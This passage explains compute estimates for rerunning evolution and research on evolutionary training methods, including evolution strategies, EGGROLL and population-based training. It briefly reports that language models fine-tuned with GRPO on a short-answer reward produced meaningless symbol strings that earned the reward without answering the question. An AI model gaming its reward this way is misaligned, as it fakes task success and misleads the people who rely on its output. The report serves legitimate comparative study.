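The time is counted from when animals separated from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but the other terms are too imprecise for the difference to matter. The number of animals is the middle of an estimate that between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, which are small worms, are alive at any time. The last term, 10⁴ FLOP per second, represents the activity of one nematode. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so this allows a little over one operation per synapse per second.

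Cotra compared the nematodes with humans. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, seven billion people perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes together. But there were very few humans for almost all of human history, and none before that, so she used the nematodes for the whole period.

Her total is about 3,000 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's estimate using simple neurons. They assume about 30 times as many neurons and 30 times as much computation for each. Their billion years is also about three times as long as the 10¹⁶ seconds to which she rounded her 600 million years. The gap is a fair indication of how uncertain both estimates are.

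Cotra gave a 10% probability to the hypothesis that transformative AI would need about as much computation as evolution used. She gave 80% to her five hypotheses that required less computation and 10% to the possibility that even evolution's amount would not be enough. She therefore put the chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms at 90%. She thought 75% would also be defensible, but couldn't see a case for 50%.

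### Sunlight, bodies and worlds

An estimate based on energy provides a check that doesn't depend on counting animals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, starts from the sunlight that reaches Earth and converts energy into computation. An earlier version of this approach used Landauer's principle, the theoretical minimum energy for a computation. Animals are far less efficient than that, so Ahuja and Schmidt based the conversion on the human body instead. Their upper limit is 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if they use the whole body's food energy, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if they use the brain's energy.

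These limits are only two to five times lower than Cotra's estimate, and they are less secure than the method makes them seem. Earth receives about 3 × 10³³ joules of sunlight in 600 million years. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts could turn all of it into about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. At that rate, the limit of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP holds only if no more than about one part in three million of the sunlight powered computation. A small share is plausible because most sunlight just warms the land and sea, but the limit then depends on the share assumed. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as an unpolished draft, and it is better read as another rough estimate than as a physical limit.

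A more serious objection is that simulating the evolution of brains also requires simulating their environment. Nuño Sempere pointed out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that neurons respond to stimuli, which the simulation has to supply. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, needed a simulated board as well as a network. Sempere did not know how detailed the environment would have to be. His examples ranged from the video game *Minecraft*, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere. Weather forecasters already use supercomputers to simulate the atmosphere alone.

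How much computation simulating the environment adds depends on how many animals can share a world. *Minecraft* needs 50 million times as much computation as one of Cotra's nematodes. If every worm had its own copy of the game, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. If 50 million worms shared each copy, the total would only double. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, similarly said that an extra 10% would be negligible given the uncertainty, but a factor of 10¹⁰ would be disastrous for the estimate.

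*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection further. A brain's computation improves that brain during its lifetime, but selection acts on DNA, and whether DNA gets copied depends on the heart, the gut and the weather as much as on neurons. The essay therefore counts one operation per second for every atom. It multiplies 10²⁸ atoms in a person by 10¹⁰ people, then by a million to include other life and its surroundings. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, although the essay gives 10⁷⁰, which doesn't follow from its factors. Its author sees little reason to think that AI would need so much.

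The objection matters less if the simulation is meant to evolve intelligence rather than reproduce the history of life, because it then needs only a world in which intelligence is useful, without all the detail of bodies and weather. Shulman and Bostrom think the best such world probably would not copy nature closely. Designers could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They could also score candidates on theorems or games, which take little computation to simulate. A sceptic can reply that no simple world has yet produced general intelligence through evolution alone, and researchers who build open-ended simulated worlds are still trying to find out what such a world would need. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate physics, but they would have to evolve in real time, and important stages might take millions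 of years.

### What engineers could save

Natural evolution was also an inefficient way to search for intelligence, because it selected for reproductive success, whether or not that required intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often favours a smaller one. Where animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Parasites and immune systems evolving against each other accounted for much of the selection, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Each life also added very little information to the search, only a count of offspring.

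Engineers could avoid much of this. They could set a series of gradually harder tests, so that small improvements earn credit, and change the settings when a population gets stuck. Cotra adds that food supply, rather than the needs of an efficient search, determined the size of animal populations. Survival is also a noisy measure of ability, and a designed test could be much less noisy. Scoring a candidate might also take only a tiny fraction of the computation its brain would perform over a natural lifetime.

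Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's total by these amounts leaves 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The first is about two billion times the largest training run on record, while a single modern AI chip could do the last in about ten seconds. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be large enough to make the approach practical.

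Cotra chose not to lower her estimate for these savings, partly because she may also have left out some of the computation needed. For example, simulating the DNA of the earliest animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. But she did use the performance of existing AI as evidence that engineers can be more efficient than evolution. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* at a professional level, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her estimate, the world's animal brains together did that much computation in less than a second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. The comparison is a little unfair to evolution, since AlphaStar can only play one game and began by imitating human players. AlphaStar also learned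 mainly by gradient descent, so it isn't evidence of what engineers could do with evolutionary search.

### The distance from present training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computation in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On Cotra's figures, that is about as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, and Epoch AI marks several of its estimates for closed models as speculative. Newer models may well have used more. If the recent trend continues, a run in late 2026 would use a few times 10²⁷ FLOP, which would close about one of the 14 orders of magnitude between Grok 4 and the evolution anchor.

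According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table shows how long growth at that rate, starting from Grok 4, would take to reach each estimate.

| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, at the whole body's rate (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ | 19 |
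| Energy, at the brain's rate (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 20 |
| Nematode brains (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 |
| All neurons, simple model (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| Nematode brains, each with its own *Minecraft* | 5 × 10⁴⁸ | 10²² | 31 |
| All neurons, most detailed model (Shulman and Bostrom) | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 36 |
| Every atom | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ | 48 |

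If compute kept growing fivefold a year, even huge disagreements over the anchor would hardly matter. Running a separate copy of *Minecraft* for every simulated worm, for example, multiplies the compute needed by 50 million but delays the date by only 11 years.

The growth can't continue for nearly that long. Part of it comes from better chips, but much of it comes from higher spending, and Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million now would cost about 70,000 times the world's annual economic output in 20 years. Longer runs have also contributed, but beyond some length, a run achieves less than a shorter one that starts later with better chips and algorithms.

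For a while, leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced of them together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Once they can no longer increase their share, their computing power can grow only as fast as the supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would take 36 years to reach Cotra's figure. If budgets stopped growing and only performance per dollar kept improving, at its recent 49% a year, it would take 83 years.

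Energy is a tighter limit than money. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in 100 million years. Either the chips or the search would have to become many millions of times more efficient before anyone could run evolution at full scale.

Gradient descent has produced models that write software and hold conversations, using a tiny fraction of this computation. Shulman and Bostrom had noted that the evolution of humans implies that evolutionary search can produce intelligence, but not that it is the only way or the easiest. The anchor was meant to estimate the computation required if no method that needs less works, so it doesn't show that capable AI must be decades away.

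Language models, however, learn from text written by people, whose brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and whose knowledge took thousands of years to accumulate. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP includes none of that. An evolutionary process that started with random nerve nets and no human data would start without the benefit of either, so the compute used to train a language model is a poor guide to how much such a process would need.

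Total computation is also a poor guide to what a system can do. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. An evolutionary run of 10⁴¹ FLOP could produce nothing interesting if its evaluator rewarded the wrong abilities.

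All these estimates are for rerunning evolution from the first neurons. An engineer can instead start with a network already trained by gradient descent, or with a working program, and score each variant in seconds or minutes. The computation this search needs depends on how many variants it tries and how much computation each trial takes, and both are small enough to measure.

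## Training network weights by evolution strategies

The simplest search of this kind keeps a network's design fixed and varies only its weights. In 2025, researchers improved language models with billions of weights this way, using an evolution strategy (ES), the method Rechenberg applied to airfoils. They tried only 30 altered copies of a model at each step, which is far too few by the usual calculation.

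### The estimator and its noise

Write the network's *d* weights as one long list, *θ*. In the version now common in machine learning, each step goes like this:

1. Draw *N* random perturbations, *ε*₁ to *ε*ₙ. Each contains *d* numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make *N* copies of the network with weights *θ* + *σε*ᵢ. The noise scale *σ* sets how far the copies stray from the original.
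3. Run every copy on the task and record its score, *R*ᵢ.
4. Multiply each perturbation by its score, average the results and divide by the noise scale.
5. Add a small multiple of the result to *θ*, discard the copies and start again.

Step 4 gives an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

If raising a weight improves the score, the copies in which it happened to go up score better on average, so the estimate for that weight is positive. In practice, the program first subtracts the population's average score from each *R*ᵢ, because a high score common to all the copies would otherwise add noise without adding information.

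ES can also improve weights when the gradient of the score is zero. Suppose a network passes a test only if one weight is above 0, and that weight is now −1. A tiny change to the weight doesn't affect the result, so the gradient is zero. But with a noise scale of 1, 15.9% of the perturbed copies pass, and 18.4% would pass if the weight were −0.9. ES climbs this smoothed score, which is the average over all possible copies around the current weights. When the perturbations are small and the score is smooth, ES nearly follows the ordinary gradient, much as in Whitelam and colleagues' analysis of small mutations.

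The trouble is how noisy the estimate becomes when there are many weights. Take a score that rises in a straight line along a gradient *g*. The scores correctly pick out, on average, the part of each perturbation that lies along *g*. But each perturbation also has parts in *d* − 1 other directions that don't affect the score, and only averaging over the copies reduces these. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that the squared error of the estimate averages (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of *g*. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

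$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d/N}}.$$

A cosine of 1 would mean the step points in exactly the right direction, and 0 would mean it is at a right angle to that direction. For a billion weights and 30 copies, the cosine is 0.00017, an angle of 89.99 degrees. The sideways part of the step is about 5,800 times as long as the useful part. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take 333 million copies per step.

The sideways movement does harm only on a curved slope, because on a straight one it leaves the score unchanged. If the score falls away equally sharply in every direction around its peak, the best step size for ES with *d* weights and *N* copies is smaller than for exact gradient ascent by a factor of 1 + (*d* + 1)/*N*. With a billion weights and 30 copies, ES would need roughly 33 million times more steps than exact gradient ascent, yet on language models it needs a few hundred steps.

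### From game players to language models

OpenAI revived the method for neural networks in 2017. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Tim Salimans and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. The results were comparable to reinforcement learning's, although ES needed more practice in the games. Its main advantage was that it ran well on many computers at once. If every computer has the random seeds that the others use to generate their perturbations, each needs to send the others only its score, a single number. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes.

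Later that year Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber published *Deep Neuroevolution*, which used a genetic algorithm to train networks with up to about four million weights. The algorithm kept the best networks as parents and added random noise to copies of them, without using crossover or estimating a gradient. On a few Atari games, the best of many randomly generated networks outscored an established reinforcement learning algorithm, so success on those games was weak evidence for any particular search method.

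Researchers then mostly did not scale ES further. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune every weight of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a particular task. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. An answer earns credit only once it is complete.

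To save memory, their program perturbs the weights in place, one layer at a time, and stores only the random seed. After scoring a copy, it regenerates the noise from the seed and subtracts it. Each copy outputs the most probable next token, so differences between the copies' scores come from their weights, not from random sampling.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two reinforcement learning methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the newer group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores each against the others, and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. With the same number of scored answers, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters went from 10.0% to 60.5% with ES and to 32.5%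 with GRPO. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, reached 14.4% with ES but barely rose above zero with GRPO. The researchers used the same settings for all the ES runs but tuned the reinforcement learning methods for each model.

A second experiment rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. Without a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned the reward without answering the question. The model trained with ES never did, even without the penalty. ES results also varied less over four runs, with a standard deviation in reward of at most 0.008, compared with 0.038 or more for GRPO.

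### How EGGROLL makes large populations cheap

The population is only thirty copies partly because a larger one would be slow. Each copy has its own version of every weight, and a graphics processor (GPU) spends most of its time moving these weights in and out of memory. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with EGGROLL, a method that restricts each perturbation to a simple pattern.

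A layer's weights form a table, or matrix, *W*. Ordinary ES draws a separate random number for every entry. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one random number for each row, a list *a*, and one for each column, a list *b*, and multiplies them to fill the table. With *a* = (1, −2) and *b* = (3, 1), the perturbation is

$$ab^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\-6&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Mathematicians call this a rank-one matrix. The program never has to write it out. To apply it to an input *x* = (2, 1), it first computes *b* · *x* = 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and then multiplies *a* by 7 to get (7, −14), which is the same answer that the full table gives. The whole calculation for one copy is

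$$(W+\sigma ab^{\top})x = Wx+\sigma a\,(b\cdot x).$$

Every copy uses the same *W*, so the GPU can do the multiplication by *W* for all of them together, then add a correction for each that takes little compute. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but its perturbation takes only 8,192 random numbers. After scoring the copies, the program averages the perturbations, weighted by their scores, as in ordinary ES. A single perturbation can change the matrix only in limited ways, but the average of thousands of different ones can change it in any way.

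Sarkar and colleagues report that this makes training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed at which the same hardware can generate text without any training. Their largest population had 1,048,576 members. They give OpenAI's 2017 maximum as 1,440, whereas Qiu and colleagues say that earlier work used 10,000 or more. (The lower figure matches the number of processor cores in OpenAI's humanoid run, so the two papers may be counting different things.)

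Kaya and Hashemi calculate that restricting the perturbations to such simple patterns adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. They also find that, even with an unlimited population, EGGROLL doesn't exactly follow the gradient of the smoothed score, and they construct a case in which it moves away from a peak. The discrepancy disappears if the score has constant curvature and shrinks as the noise scale falls, so it may rarely matter in practice.

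The released version of EGGROLL scores each perturbation twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi score it once and compare the result with the average score of the other perturbed copies of the model, which leaves time for more perturbations or more steps. In 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with equal running time, this change improved results by a statistically significant margin in 11 and significantly worsened them in none. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.1 points higher with the change than with ordinary EGGROLL.

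Sarkar and colleagues also compared EGGROLL with GRPO, mainly on RWKV models. These recurrent language models keep a memory of fixed size however long the text is, so more copies fit on each GPU. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, using the same GPU for the same time. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. Qwen models are transformers, like most large language models, and need more memory as the text gets longer. The two methods performed about equally on them, so part of EGGROLL's lead came from the choice of model.

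### Evolution strategies against GRPO

Three studies in 2026 repeated the comparison with GRPO and also looked at what else changed in the models: *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues), *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan), and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues). All three used about 30 copies per step.

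| Study | Models and training | Accuracy of ES against GRPO | Other abilities after ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Seven models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters; Countdown | Ahead on all seven, by 2 to 28 points | Answers stayed closer to the original model's than with GRPO |
| Abdi and colleagues | Two models, 1 and 1.5 billion; 200 examples from each of four tasks | Behind in seven of eight cases, usually by 3 to 4 points | About a 10% fall on a common-sense test |
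| Hoy and colleagues | Mainly one model, 4 billion; 200 examples from each of four tasks | Ahead on all four tasks after 300 steps, by 1.5 to 5 points | General knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% after four tasks in a row |
| Ba and colleagues | Four models, 1.5 to 7 billion; two large sets of maths problems | Behind by 1 to 3 points with one attempt, ahead by 1 to 3 with 32 | Mostly preserved |

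The clearest conflict is over Countdown, where Abdi and colleagues trained two of the same models as Qiu and colleagues. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ES scored 37.3% in Qiu and colleagues' study and 53.0% in Abdi and colleagues' study, while GRPO scored 14.8% and 56.4%. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ES scored about the same in both studies, 16.8% and 15.2%, but GRPO scored 14.5% in the first and 37.6% in the second. Much of the advantage Qiu and colleagues found for ES therefore came from a weak GRPO result. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but their gap on the Llama model is 22 points. They suggest that differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation could explain the disagreement between the studies.

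The claim that ES gives more consistent results has held up better. Hoy and colleagues trained their main model on the four tasks in sequence, with three random seeds. Accuracy on the task just learned had a standard deviation across seeds of at most 1.0 point for ES and between 1.3 and 7.3 points for GRPO.

Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO the same amount of computation and measured how often a model solves a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. The second measure matters when answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming. GRPO did better on the first measure, but it tends to concentrate the model on a few ways of answering. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the model trained with GRPO on GSM8K did worse than the original model with both 16 and 32 attempts. ES kept more variety, and on the Llama model, average success in 32 attempts was 78.6% before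 training, 77.0% after GRPO and 80.4% after ES.

Two of the six tests in that set are multiple-choice, and 32 random guesses will almost certainly include the right option, so success on those tests measures the variety of a model's answers more than its reasoning. Without them, ES still leads GRPO with 32 attempts on all three models trained on GSM8K, by about 1 to 3 points. But its gains over the untrained models are small, and on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model its accuracy with one attempt fell slightly, from 60.1% to 59.6%.

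Ba and colleagues also split training between the two methods. On the harder maths problems, using ES for the first half of a run and GRPO for the second gave the highest success rate within 32 attempts, 79.2%, and kept most of GRPO's gain in single-attempt success.

### Whether evolution strategies make models forget

Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities it had before. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. With ES, HellaSwag accuracy kept falling even after Countdown accuracy stopped improving at about 200 steps. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level.

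They blamed the large changes ES made to the weights. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while ES altered nearly all of them.

Hoy and colleagues found distances 87 to 107 times as large as GRPO's, and explain them as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, nothing steers the perturbations and nothing cancels them, so they accumulate. After *T* steps with step size *α*, the expected squared distance is

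$$\frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}.$$

The experiment used a step size of 0.00075, 100 steps per task, about 4 billion weights and 30 copies. For these settings, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all the movement was therefore noise, as the cosine formula predicts, even though the model's accuracy on Countdown had risen from about 20% to 75%. Blends of the ES and GRPO weights in various proportions worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that most of the noise has little effect on the trained tasks.

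Training with ES weakened some of the models' other abilities. After four tasks in sequence, the main model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points with ES and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. In a single run, a smaller Llama model's Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% while it learned the next three tasks with ES. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. However, the main model's score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

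Ba and colleagues dispute the link between how far a model's weights move and how much it forgets. The weights of their ES models moved over 40 times as far as those of their GRPO models, but the ES models mostly kept their performance on tasks outside the training set. Ba and colleagues attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a small training set instead of the general task. Abdi and colleagues trained on 200 examples, whereas GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems.

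Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but a model trained with GRPO on the same 200 examples forgot much less. Hoy and colleagues also moved a model's weights in purely random directions, which can't overfit to anything, and its general abilities declined much as they did along the direction ES had taken. This suggests that moving the weights far enough harms a model even without overfitting. The studies differ in their models, tasks and numbers of steps as well as in the amount of data, so an experiment that varied only the number of training examples would help separate the two explanations. The random-walk formula suggests that fewer steps, smaller steps or more copies would reduce forgetting. When Hoy and colleagues cut ES from 300 steps per task to 100, the model retained its earlier tasks much better.

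### Why thirty copies can be enough

The pessimistic calculation assumed that the score curves in every direction. If it curves in only *r* directions and is flat in the rest, noise along the flat directions doesn't affect the score, and ES is slower than exact gradient ascent by a factor of about 1 + (*r* + 1)/*N*, regardless of the number of weights. With *N* = 30 copies and *r* = 300 curved directions, ES needs about 11 times as many steps as exact gradient ascent, rather than 33 million times as many.

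Some independent evidence suggests that fine-tuning is low-dimensional in this sense. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021), Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues restricted training to a few randomly chosen directions in the space of all weights. On one language task, 200 directions were enough for 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning, and larger models tended to need fewer. Qiu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their result. Hoy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qiyao Liang and others, which found that the fine-tuning score curves in only a small number of directions.

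The experiments on ES itself don't yet show how small that number is. The random-walk formula matched the measured distances to within about 4%, but 4% of 4 billion weights is 160 million, so the match is consistent with either hundreds or millions of important directions. Ba and colleagues found that they could undo the smallest 78% to 93% of the weight changes, depending on the model, and keep most of the improvement. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, that still left roughly 100 million changed weights.

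Another explanation is that many good solutions surround a trained model, so even a small population will contain a few. On any slope, half of all random perturbations help, but usually by too little to notice. Ba and colleagues draw on *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola, for the idea that perturbations that improve particular tasks are dense around a pretrained model's weights, and denser in larger models. If one perturbation in ten brings a clear improvement, 30 perturbed copies will contain three on average, but if only one in a million does, they will almost certainly contain none.

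Ba and colleagues tested a consequence of this by training Qwen models of three sizes on GSM8K with different population sizes. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the final reward by 0.035 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.005 for the 1.5-billion model and 0.003 for the 3-billion model. If every weight mattered equally, larger models would need larger populations, but here they lost less reward from the cut. This trend fits both explanations. The two are compatible, because when a score depends on few directions, many different sets of weights can perform equally well.

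Qiu and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning explores by choosing tokens at random, so a long answer contains hundreds of random choices, and the final score doesn't show which of them mattered. ES makes one random choice, the perturbation, and keeps it for the whole answer. They think this could explain why ES gives steadier results and why it seldom finds tricks such as the meaningless symbols, but they say direct evidence is still missing.

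### What evolution strategies save and what they cost

ES needs less memory because it only runs the network forwards. Backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the usual training algorithm, Adam, stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for running the model. For 14 billion weights, that is 224 gigabytes compared with 28. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours. They found GRPO infeasible for this model because of the memory Adam needs. The model's accuracy on the problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 7% to 33%.

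ES can also train systems that have no useful gradient, such as spiking neural networks. Neurons in these networks send all-or-nothing pulses, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Engineers usually get around this by treating the pulse as smooth during backpropagation. In *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, Patankar and Gowda (2026) instead used EGGROLL to train a small spiking network to recognize handwritten digits. It classified 79.2% correctly, compared with 94.0% for the usual method. Their ES runs lasted only 100 generations, so longer runs might narrow the gap.

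Evolution strategies (ES) need many more forward passes than backpropagation. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning the extra computation is modest, because GRPO also has to generate several answers to every question and then process them again to compute gradients. Ba and colleagues treated 32 model copies in ES as equal in computation to 8 answers per question in GRPO. Both methods learn from a single score per answer, so backpropagation has less of an advantage than usual.

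ES is much less suited to pretraining, because every token has its own error and ES adds these errors into one number per copy. Every explanation of why 30 copies are enough also depends on the model already being pretrained. Pretraining starts from random weights, so there is no trained model with good solutions close by, and no reason to expect that only a few directions matter.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain one language model from scratch, with a design that would be awkward for backpropagation. All its weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and it replaces the usual nonlinear functions between layers with the clipping of numbers outside that range. The model is a recurrent network with six layers, each 256 units wide, that predicts text one character at a time. With the largest population, 1,048,576, its error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with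 the same number of layers and the same width, trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58.

That result shows that ES can train a language model of this size without gradients, but the ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. The comparison also used plain gradient descent for the transformer instead of Adam, which developers normally use and which usually does much better. Both errors are high, since the file compressor gzip needs about 3 bits per byte for English text and large language models need less than 1. Small populations did far worse, and a network of this shape probably has only a few million weights, so the best run used about one copy for every few weights. At that ratio, a model with hundreds of billions of weights would need a population of at least tens of billions.

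Sarkar and colleagues suggest a narrower use, when data is scarce and computation is plentiful, because a larger population extracts more from the same text. Developers who are running out of good text might one day accept using more computation for this reason, though probably not 180 times as much.

The largest language model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and the researchers came mostly from universities and Cognizant, an IT services company. In early 2026 Abdi and colleagues wrote that language models were fine-tuned and adapted exclusively with gradient-based methods. Frontier developers publish little about how they train their models, so one could be using ES without saying so, but there is no public sign of it in this work.

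## Evolving hyperparameters, architectures and learning rules around gradient descent

Some evolutionary methods still train a network's weights by gradient descent, whereas evolution strategies replace it. Gradient descent runs in an inner loop, and an outer loop uses selection to optimize what gradient descent usually cannot, such as the learning rate, the arrangement of the layers and the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The outer loop takes a lot of compute because scoring each candidate usually requires a training run.

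### Population-based training

Researchers call the settings that gradient descent doesn't learn, such as the learning rate, hyperparameters. They usually choose them by training the same network many times with different settings and keeping the best run. This spends as much computation on bad settings as on good ones. It also finds a single fixed value, although the best learning rate usually changes as training goes on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed that the runs copy one another on the way:

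1. Each network in a population trains by gradient descent for a while with its own settings.
2. The program scores every network on the measure that matters, which need not be the one that gradient descent is reducing.
3. In one version, a network in the bottom 20% takes over the weights and settings of a random network in the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues.

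The main experiments compared this procedure with training the same number of networks separately on random settings. On DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game levels, a population of 40 raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games, the average rose from 147% to 181%. The gain was small in English-to-German translation, where people had already tuned the settings at length. The score rose from 22.30 to 22.65 on the standard BLEU scale, and the population found a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-tuned one.

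On DeepMind Lab, copying the weights or varying the settings alone gave a smaller gain than doing both. Restarting training with the population's final settings also did worse than the full method, so much of the benefit came from changing the settings during training. Populations of ten or fewer gave unreliable results, while 20 to 40 were usually enough.

Inheritance in population-based training is Lamarckian, unlike in the Baldwin effect, because each copy keeps its parent's trained weights. This lets a whole population finish in the time of one ordinary run. The weakness is that selection acts on the current score. For example, cutting the learning rate early often improves a network immediately but leaves it worse off at the end, and a network that does this will still spread through the population. For a similar reason, natural selection keeps mutation rates too low for long-term adaptation.

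Researchers are still working on this problem. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) divides the population into groups that undergo selection at different intervals, which gives slower improvements time to appear. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) uses restarts to adjust the interval. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models population-based training mathematically as fast gradient training interrupted by slower genetic updates. Most of this work uses networks small enough for researchers to train dozens of them.

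A developer of a large language model would have to pay for 20 or more full-size runs at once. Developers commonly tune a small model instead and transfer the settings to the large one. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) how to scale up a network while keeping its best learning rate nearly constant. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost 7% as much as training the large model once.

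### Capture the flag and the AlphaStar league

Population-based training had its most striking success in a video game, where it also evolved the agents' rewards. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of *Quake III Arena*. In each five-minute game, two teams try to steal each other's flags on a map that neither has seen before. An agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because a single win or loss gives too little information about the thousands of actions in a game.

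The game also gives points for events such as picking up a flag. Each agent had its own internal reward, which assigned a value to each kind of event, and reinforcement learning in the inner loop trained the agent to maximize it. The outer loop copied the agents that won more often and mutated the event values, learning rate and other settings. Byrnes thinks evolution plays a similar role in the brain by supplying the rewards that direct learning.

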